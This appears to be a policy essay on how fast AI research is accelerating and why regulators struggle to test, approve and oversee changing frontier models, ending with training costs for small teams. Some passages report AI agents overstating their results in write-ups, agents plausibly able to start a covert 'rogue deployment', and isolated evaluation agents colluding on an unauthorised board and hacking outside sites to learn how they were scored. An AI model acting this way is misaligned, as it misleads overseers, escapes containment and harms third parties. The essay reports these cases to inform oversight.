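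METR relied on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation included unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably think there had been one jump, with Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. An agency that tests only released products would have the same difficulty detecting a lasting change.

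A confidence interval covers only noise in the data and assumes that the method is right. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the drop, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. All these figures are for tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that they apply neatly to messier work, and the benchmarks are becoming less useful, a problem that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving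 rapidly*.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research done without much help from the AI of the time, in a statement from April 2026.

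*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024, raises a good objection to crediting AI coding agents with speeding up model improvement. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and no coding agent of that time was good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI, which also has good agents, might have been expected to speed up a second time, but each company sped up only once.

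METR partly agrees with this, since it does not credit AI with most of the initial acceleration. It disagrees about what keeps the pace up now, but its main reasons for crediting AI are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the topics it could not discuss, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

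The access revealed information that the public would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning line. The public evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up is stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

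### What AI does inside the labs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an analysis from 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

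Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so a rising success rate could partly mean they have learned what agents are good at. The rate could also understate progress if they now delegate harder work. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests they do, with longer and higher-level tasks becoming more common. An AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, which is another source of error.

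According to the same September figures, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff before June 2026, but by mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

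If choosing and inventing methods is the hard part of research, then agents could do a great deal of coding and monitoring without being close to replacing a researcher. Epoch AI tested this directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how agents received a research problem, spent thousands of dollars on computing for experiments, and tried to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. They picked a method that the models had never seen, so that the agents couldn't simply recall it. The score was:

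share of human gain = (agent's result − starting result) / (human method's result − starting result)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious problem in a lab that relied on them.

This was a single comparison, with a method good enough for its human inventors to publish. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match a particular published result on demand. But Epoch AI found a similar gap in more ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, including research planning and graphic design. The best two scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. AI had failed every task in an attempt the previous February.

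METR's estimate and Epoch AI's test are consistent. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Research would still speed up a good deal if people came up with the main ideas and agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, so that people found out sooner which ideas work. How much it could speed up depends on the parts that AI does not yet do.

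### Bottlenecks

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures lines of code, not their quality. Research also involves work other than coding. If a researcher spends half the day coding and needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output.

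Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the code figures to work out how strict that limit is. With truly fixed proportions, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because they would have no other work to match it with. They wrote eight times as much, so code must be able to replace some other effort, for example by letting a researcher run an experiment instead of thinking at length about its likely outcome. A standard economic formula for partly replaceable inputs gives:

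researcher's speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa estimates about 2.5 after allowing for less valuable code. The true figure could be lower if AI writes wordier programs or if researchers produce tools they hardly need. It could also be higher, because Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding.

A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast does not make the lab's models improve 2.5 times as fast, because testing ideas takes computing power and faster agents do not create more of it. Computing power is valuable enough that OpenAI's researchers moved most of it to other models when security restrictions limited its use in August 2026. The restrictions cut the computing power going to reinforcement learning on the company's Astra models by 59% within a week, and increased use on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

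Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the help that researchers must be getting. Models improve for two reasons: companies train them with more compute, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each reason used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Their pace has tripled. Discovering methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

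pace of discovery = √(labour × experimental compute)

Tripling the pace with the same experimental compute therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, depending on the assumptions, then guesses that the figure is about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

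That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because people are evidently poor judges of their own speed. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though their inexperience with the tools explains some of this. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work about 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave lower estimates than any other group.

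Kwa's figure gives a quite different result in Cotra's formula. If labour is 2.5 times as productive, researchers discover methods about 1.6 times as fast (√2.5). If training compute still contributes one unit, total progress rises from 2 units to 2.6, or 1.3 times the old pace. Kwa's data are from the spring and cover only coding, so they could understate the help researchers had by October. Still, METR's central estimate requires much more from AI than the code figures can establish, and 1.3 is the bottom of the range METR would have found unsurprising.

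### When the loop compounds and when it fades

So far this arithmetic explains a faster pace. In a loop, each improvement also makes the next one come sooner. This happens if each new generation of models speeds up research by a larger factor than the increase in work needed for the following generation. That work usually increases, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first.

time for next generation = time for this one × (growth in work needed / growth in research speed)

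The loop compounds when research speed grows by more than the work each new generation requires, because each generation then takes less time than the last. If the work grows by more, generations take longer and the loop fades, even though AI is still helping. In July 2026, METR published a note on an economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

In an invented example, the first generation lasts 12 months, each generation doubles researchers' effective labour, and the next takes 1.5 times as much work. By the square-root formula, doubling labour alone makes research √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. That is less than 1.5, so each generation takes slightly longer than the last and the loop slowly fades. The loop compounds if the company also adds enough computing power for experiments.

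| Extra experimental compute with each generation | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| 30% more | 12 months | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Small changes in the assumed values decide the outcome, and nobody has measured those values well. The bottom row also shows why a compounding loop cannot continue forever. Its times add up to no more than 48 months however many generations follow, so a loop that never stopped would produce infinitely many new models in four years. Some limit, such as the time a training run takes or the supply of chips, would slow it first.

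Compute is growing quickly for now. Kwa puts the increase at about threefold a year, enough to speed up research by around 1.6 times annually even if labour did not grow. AI revenue funds part of this growth. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which the companies spend on chips. This loop is slower than one inside a lab because it requires building factories and power stations.

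Cotra thinks the laboratory loop could compound very fast, and that extending the trend would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But the public data do not yet show a loop speeding itself up. Since its break in late 2025, Anthropic's line on the index has been roughly straight, as far as nostalgebraist can tell from a few noisy points, and a one-off increase in pace would look the same. Cotra would reply that a straight line already requires growing help from AI, because discoveries get harder while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on how quickly discoveries get harder.

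### What a faster pace does to an 18-month rule

A faster pace affects regulators whether or not the loop will compound. Suppose an agency starts by studying the best models available and takes 18 months to write a rule. At 1.9 times the old pace, models advance as far in those 18 months as they used to in about 34 (18 × 1.9). For the models to change no more than they once did in 18 months, the agency would have to finish in about 9.5 months (18 ÷ 1.9).

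| Pace compared with the old one | Old-pace progress during an 18-month process | Time in which 18 months of old-pace progress now happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 23 months | 14 months |
| 1.9 times | 34 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 times | 54 months | 6 months |

At 1.3 times the old pace, an efficient agency could keep up by cutting four months from its timetable. At three times, it would have to finish the whole job in six months, which leaves little room for publishing a draft and answering objections, so ordinary rule-making probably couldn't keep up by hurrying. METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out either case.

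The table assumes a steady pace. If the pace rose evenly from 1.9 to 3 during the 18 months, models would make about as much progress as in 44 months at the old pace. The table also assumes that the agency never looks at new evidence after its first study. If the agency tested the latest models shortly before finishing, its rule would be much less out of date. Some rules also age more slowly than others. The months measure progress on well-specified tasks, mostly in coding and mathematics, so a rule about which models can find software flaws would go out of date quickly, but a rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine would not.

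## Testing and approving a product that keeps changing

Even a regulator who could write rules as fast as AI changes would have to decide what to approve. A test result applies to one version of a model, with one set of instructions and tools, on one date. A chatbot with ten tools that customers can switch on or off has 1,024 possible combinations (2 to the power of 10). If the provider also rewrites the instructions every week, the total passes 50,000 in a year. Testers can try a few of these, but they have to assume the rest behave similarly.

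### When models outgrow a test

A test separates two models well only if its tasks are about as hard as the models can manage. Suppose one model is two units more capable than another under the formula behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, with *a* set to 1, and both attempt 38 tasks. If the tasks match the weaker model's ability, it should complete about 19 and the stronger model about 33. If the tasks are five units easier, the weaker model should complete all 38 about 77% of the time and the stronger one 97%, so the two will usually get the same score.

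As an evaluator's own tests become less informative, the evaluator depends more on the company it is evaluating. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 still made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and METR judged that it probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had to rely partly on information from Anthropic to reach that judgment. For Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days for a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary.

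METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, which represents more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If a law had imposed extra duties on models with a horizon above 24 hours, regulators could not have determined from this result whether it covered Opus 4.6.

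METR responded by making the test harder. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these can still show improvement, but people have to grade much of the work. Calibrating a month-long task by timing three experts also takes three months of labour, so METR often has to estimate how long people would need.

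Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Still, a regulator who based a limit on benchmarks might restrict a model that is much less useful in practice than its score suggests, or miss a dangerous one because every recent model gets a perfect score.

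### Abilities and gaps that come to light later

Even a perfect test would go out of date when somebody connected the model to a new tool. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most raised benchmark scores as much as training the model with more than five times the computing power would have. Developing a technique usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a regulator who relied on training compute would see almost no change in a model that had become much more capable.

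People also discover behaviour that was already there but that testing missed. If a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Users who send 100 million prompts a day will see it about 100 times.

People sometimes use a different version of a system from the one that was tested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The company had not noticed, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. The model had not changed, but the February assessment relied on a safeguard that these contractors' version lacked.

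### Risks before release

Product rules usually start to apply when a product reaches the market. But AI companies use new models internally first, and they never release some of them. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release a system it called Model 2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An agency that examined only public models would have missed Model 2, the model most useful for building the next generation.

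METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The agents harmed an outside company while OpenAI was still testing them, so an inspection at public release would have come too late.

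The break-in led Anthropic to review its own past tests. According to Mowshowitz, the review found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic had missed all of these cases at the time, although it monitors its agents more than some other companies do.

The law only partly covers companies' internal use of AI models. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider puts a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, those duties should not apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, every three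 months unless they set another reasonable schedule. General laws also apply, but often only after harm has occurred. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, four months after it happened.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including some software that learns. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA had already tried the idea by February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, a program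 that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

A hypothetical program flags suspected bleeding on brain scans. It catches 92% of bleeds on two makers' scanners and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. The company plans to retrain it for a third maker's scanner. Under the approved plan, the company must test the new version on scans it kept out of training. The new version must catch at least 92% of bleeds on the old scanners and 90% on the new one, and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans.

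| What the company does | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains for the third scanner | 93% on old scanners, 91% on the new one, 9% false alarms | It can release the update |
| Retrains for the third scanner | 93% on old scanners, 86% on the new one, 9% false alarms | It can't release the update under the plan |
| Adds detection of skull fractures | Any | It needs to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't include this change |

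This works because the program has one task, doctors can check whether a scan shows a bleed, and the company can list the changes it is likely to make. An open-ended chatbot meets none of these conditions. A plan could include specific promises, for example that each new version will refuse at least as many requests for help with nerve agents as the last. But it would not cover a dangerous ability that nobody expected, and keeping one promise is little evidence of how the chatbot behaves in other ways.

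The regulator could instead approve the company's process for testing every new version. The FDA began a pilot of a similar idea in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung. It would have assessed a software maker's general quality and then approved its products after a lighter review. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would require new legislation. Approving the process suits a changing product better, but the regulator would have to trust the company's tests, and the tests for frontier models have the weaknesses METR found.

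### When a change makes a new product

The EU's AI Act lets some products change without a new assessment. A provider must assess whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Planned changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider documented them at the start, which is similar to the FDA's rule.

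Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and its documentation says the software will be retrained every year on new applications. The retraining needs no new assessment if the results stay within the planned limits. If the company adapts the software to choose which employees to dismiss, it has changed the software's purpose and must assess the system again. Providers of employment software carry out this assessment themselves, so it depends a good deal on their honesty and skill.

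A general chatbot doesn't have an intended purpose of this kind, so the high-risk rules do not usually apply to it. If an employer adapts it to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. This is a sensible way to handle a deliberate new use, but it helps less when thousands of managers paste applications into an ordinary chatbot without anyone deciding that the company has a hiring system.

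A separate test covers changes to the underlying model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set out when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

A company that modifies a model takes on duties, for its modification only, if it uses more than one third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission treats one third as a guide and provides substitute figures for companies that can't find out how much compute the original took. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A small company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations uses about one six-thousandth of the original amount, far below the threshold.

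This keeps small firms from having to document a model they did not train, and it is easy to calculate. But the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied can greatly increase a model's abilities for less than 1% of its training cost. A modification can therefore have a large effect on safety without making anyone a provider, because the test measures how much work went into the change, which indicates almost nothing about its effects.

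The original developer has a different problem, because its updates are frequent and often large. Under the same guidelines, its further training of a model counts as part of that model's life, so updates do not become new products. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout that life. This suits an open-ended chatbot better than a one-off approval would. It also leaves the developer to make most of the judgements about its own model, at least until the authorities ask for evidence.

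### A company's own warning line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds at which the company plans to take further precautions. It will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

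In this definition, doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and research methods each contribute a threefold improvement a year, the annual gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would raise that to 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

A threshold based on the overall pace of progress makes sense when individual tests stop working. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had reached their ceiling by August 2026, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But the pace is visible only after several models exist, when the research behind them has already been done. That delay contributed to a dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's changing statements, including those in its share prospectus.

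| Date in 2026 | Statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, on events up to 15 July | AI has sped up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | The company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
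| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | The July models had plausibly crossed the line, but the risk of catastrophe from them was low |
| 6 November | Cotra, in a personal capacity | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

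The last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading. The August disagreement was also narrower than it looks. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the line. According to Brinsa, METR complained that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

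The measurements were inconclusive because a doubling fell well inside the range of METR's estimates. Cotra reached a firmer conclusion by comparing METR's public report with the policy's wording, without seeing the redacted evidence. Anthropic's final decision rests partly on forecasts, which outsiders can't check because the company had METR omit its forecasts for future models from the published assessment. Readers know that Anthropic considers the threshold met, but not which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expects them to arrive.

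Anthropic does not have to stop if it crosses the line. The company plans ambitious security research, better tests of whether its models behave as intended, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats. It will also publish reports with outside review. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an earlier version of the policy included a commitment to pause development, which Anthropic removed in February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

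Mowshowitz objects that a threshold is supposed to settle what a company will do before it has a reason to argue for an exception. Mowshowitz expects companies to change the threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. They will probably also take precautions with a model that seems dangerous, even if it stays below the threshold. That flexibility can produce good decisions, but outsiders can then learn little from the threshold and have to trust the company's judgement.

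Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so a fixed test written into a policy could soon be the wrong one. If one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development. Anthropic can also change its thresholds much faster than legislators can change a law, and it issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Allowing for expected as well as observed progress lets the company act before the evidence is complete. That is hard to write into a law that companies will challenge in court.

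The policy has also led Anthropic to disclose bad news, including the missing filters and an increase in its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports but came to think they were valuable, because the company did not have to reveal much of this. These disclosures don't show that the company has set the right thresholds. Anthropic itself says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether each case was good enough.

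### Assessors who stay

METR's reviews show why someone outside an AI company should check the company's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence. It found that Anthropic's report did not support the conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed the weak argument, and similar reasoning might lead to a wrong conclusion next time.

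The terms of outside review have been changing along with the models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) access similar to an employee's for six METR staff. It gave up its veto over their reports but kept a right to make narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

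Assessors who stay at a company can deal with all the failures described above. They can see models before release and notice when somebody changes a tool or switches off a filter. If their tests can no longer distinguish the best models, they can look at how quickly the company's research is moving. METR has already benefited from working at Anthropic, where it learned when models became available to most staff and so could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It did not try the unreleased models itself on that occasion.

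Anthropic compares its new arrangement with the examiners who work full time inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and their agencies can order a bank to change. METR has access because the companies agreed to it, and it can't stop a training run or a release. METR is also small, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases.

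Legal powers would help only if regulators used them. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. Examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses, but their superiors were slow to make the bank fix them.

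## What small teams can build and what they cannot

METR can place staff inside a handful of AI companies, but it couldn't do that with thousands of developers, some of whom no regulator has heard of. The reach of this kind of oversight therefore depends on what small teams can build for themselves.

"Building AI" covers at least five kinds of work. A team can train a frontier model, train a small model from scratch, distil a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs, fine-tune an open-weight model, or build a product on someone else's model. The table adds a row for companies that train models a few months behind the frontier, because their costs are so different from the leaders'.

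| What the team makes | Money | People | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final training run; billions a year including research | Thousands | Months, on tens of thousands of data-centre chips or more |
| A model some months behind | Roughly $7 million to $33 million for the final run; $140 million or more a year including research | Hundreds | Months, on thousands of chips |
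| A small chatbot trained from scratch | $50 to $100 | One | Two to four hours, on eight rented chips |
| A distilled model | About $2,000 for training, plus $1,000 to $120,000 for the stronger model's answers | One or a few | Four or five days, on eight chips |
| A fine-tuned model | About $50 | One | Three hours, on eight chips |
| A product on someone else's model | $170 to $12,000 a month for 1,000 regular users | One or more | Days or weeks, on a laptop |

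The staff numbers are rough. The costs of distilling, fine-tuning and running a product are worked examples that use published prices.

### Training at or near the frontier

A company pays for much more than the final training run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on final runs, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* attributes 29% to 49% of development costs to research staff.

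Companies a little behind the leaders spend far less. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in the year before each went public. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's spending and 12% of Z.ai's, or roughly $30 million at each company. To estimate what a run costs, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

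The cost estimates here assume a chip that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, achieves 15% to 35% of that in practice and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. At the midpoints of both ranges, that training would take 6.5 million chip-hours and cost $15 million. The extremes put the cost between $7 million and $33 million. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, two points below GPT-5, which had come out nearly six months earlier and perhaps took 11 times as many operations to train.

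DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek said that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people still took it as the price of catching up with OpenAI. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's computing budget as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total cost would have been about $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries.

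A follower can in principle skip some of the research, because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu reasonably call the evidence inconclusive, because there are only three companies to compare.

### A chatbot for less than $100

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from scratch and provides a web page for talking to it. According to Willison's *nanochat*, the recommended method is to rent a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for about $24 an hour. After four hours of training, the model can hold a simple conversation. After 12, it slightly outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019.

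By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that beat GPT-2's score in about three hours for $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March, contributors had cut the time to two hours, which would cost about $48 at the same hourly rate. AI agents now help with this kind of work. In a similar public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, agents had received credit for four recent improvements by April 2026 (METR, 2026).

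OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would misuse it. Anyone with a credit card can now train an equivalent model in an afternoon. Few people worry about this, because much better models are free to download. Someone who trains a cheap model from scratch does not depend on any supplier, but the model can do almost nothing that would concern a regulator.

### Starting from somebody else's model

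Distillation lets a small team get some of a large model's ability without repeating its training. The team collects the large model's answers to many questions, then trains a smaller model to produce similar answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. By Denain and Wu's formula, this requires 860 chip-hours and costs about $2,000. The answers used as training data can cost more than the training itself. At the prices in The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, 4 billion tokens of output cost about $1,100 from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $120,000 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Companies collect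 answers on a larger scale. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks may have yielded 100 billion tokens.

Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9% and 33.8%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the smallest version scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for the original. A team that wants one narrow skill can therefore use a much smaller model than a team that wants a general assistant. Epoch AI would be surprised if a copy a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

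Fine-tuning costs even less. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of 750 novels, takes about 22 chip-hours and costs about $50. A developer can do this in under three hours on the machine that Karpathy suggests renting. Preparing good examples may take weeks, so the developer's time will often cost more than renting the chips.

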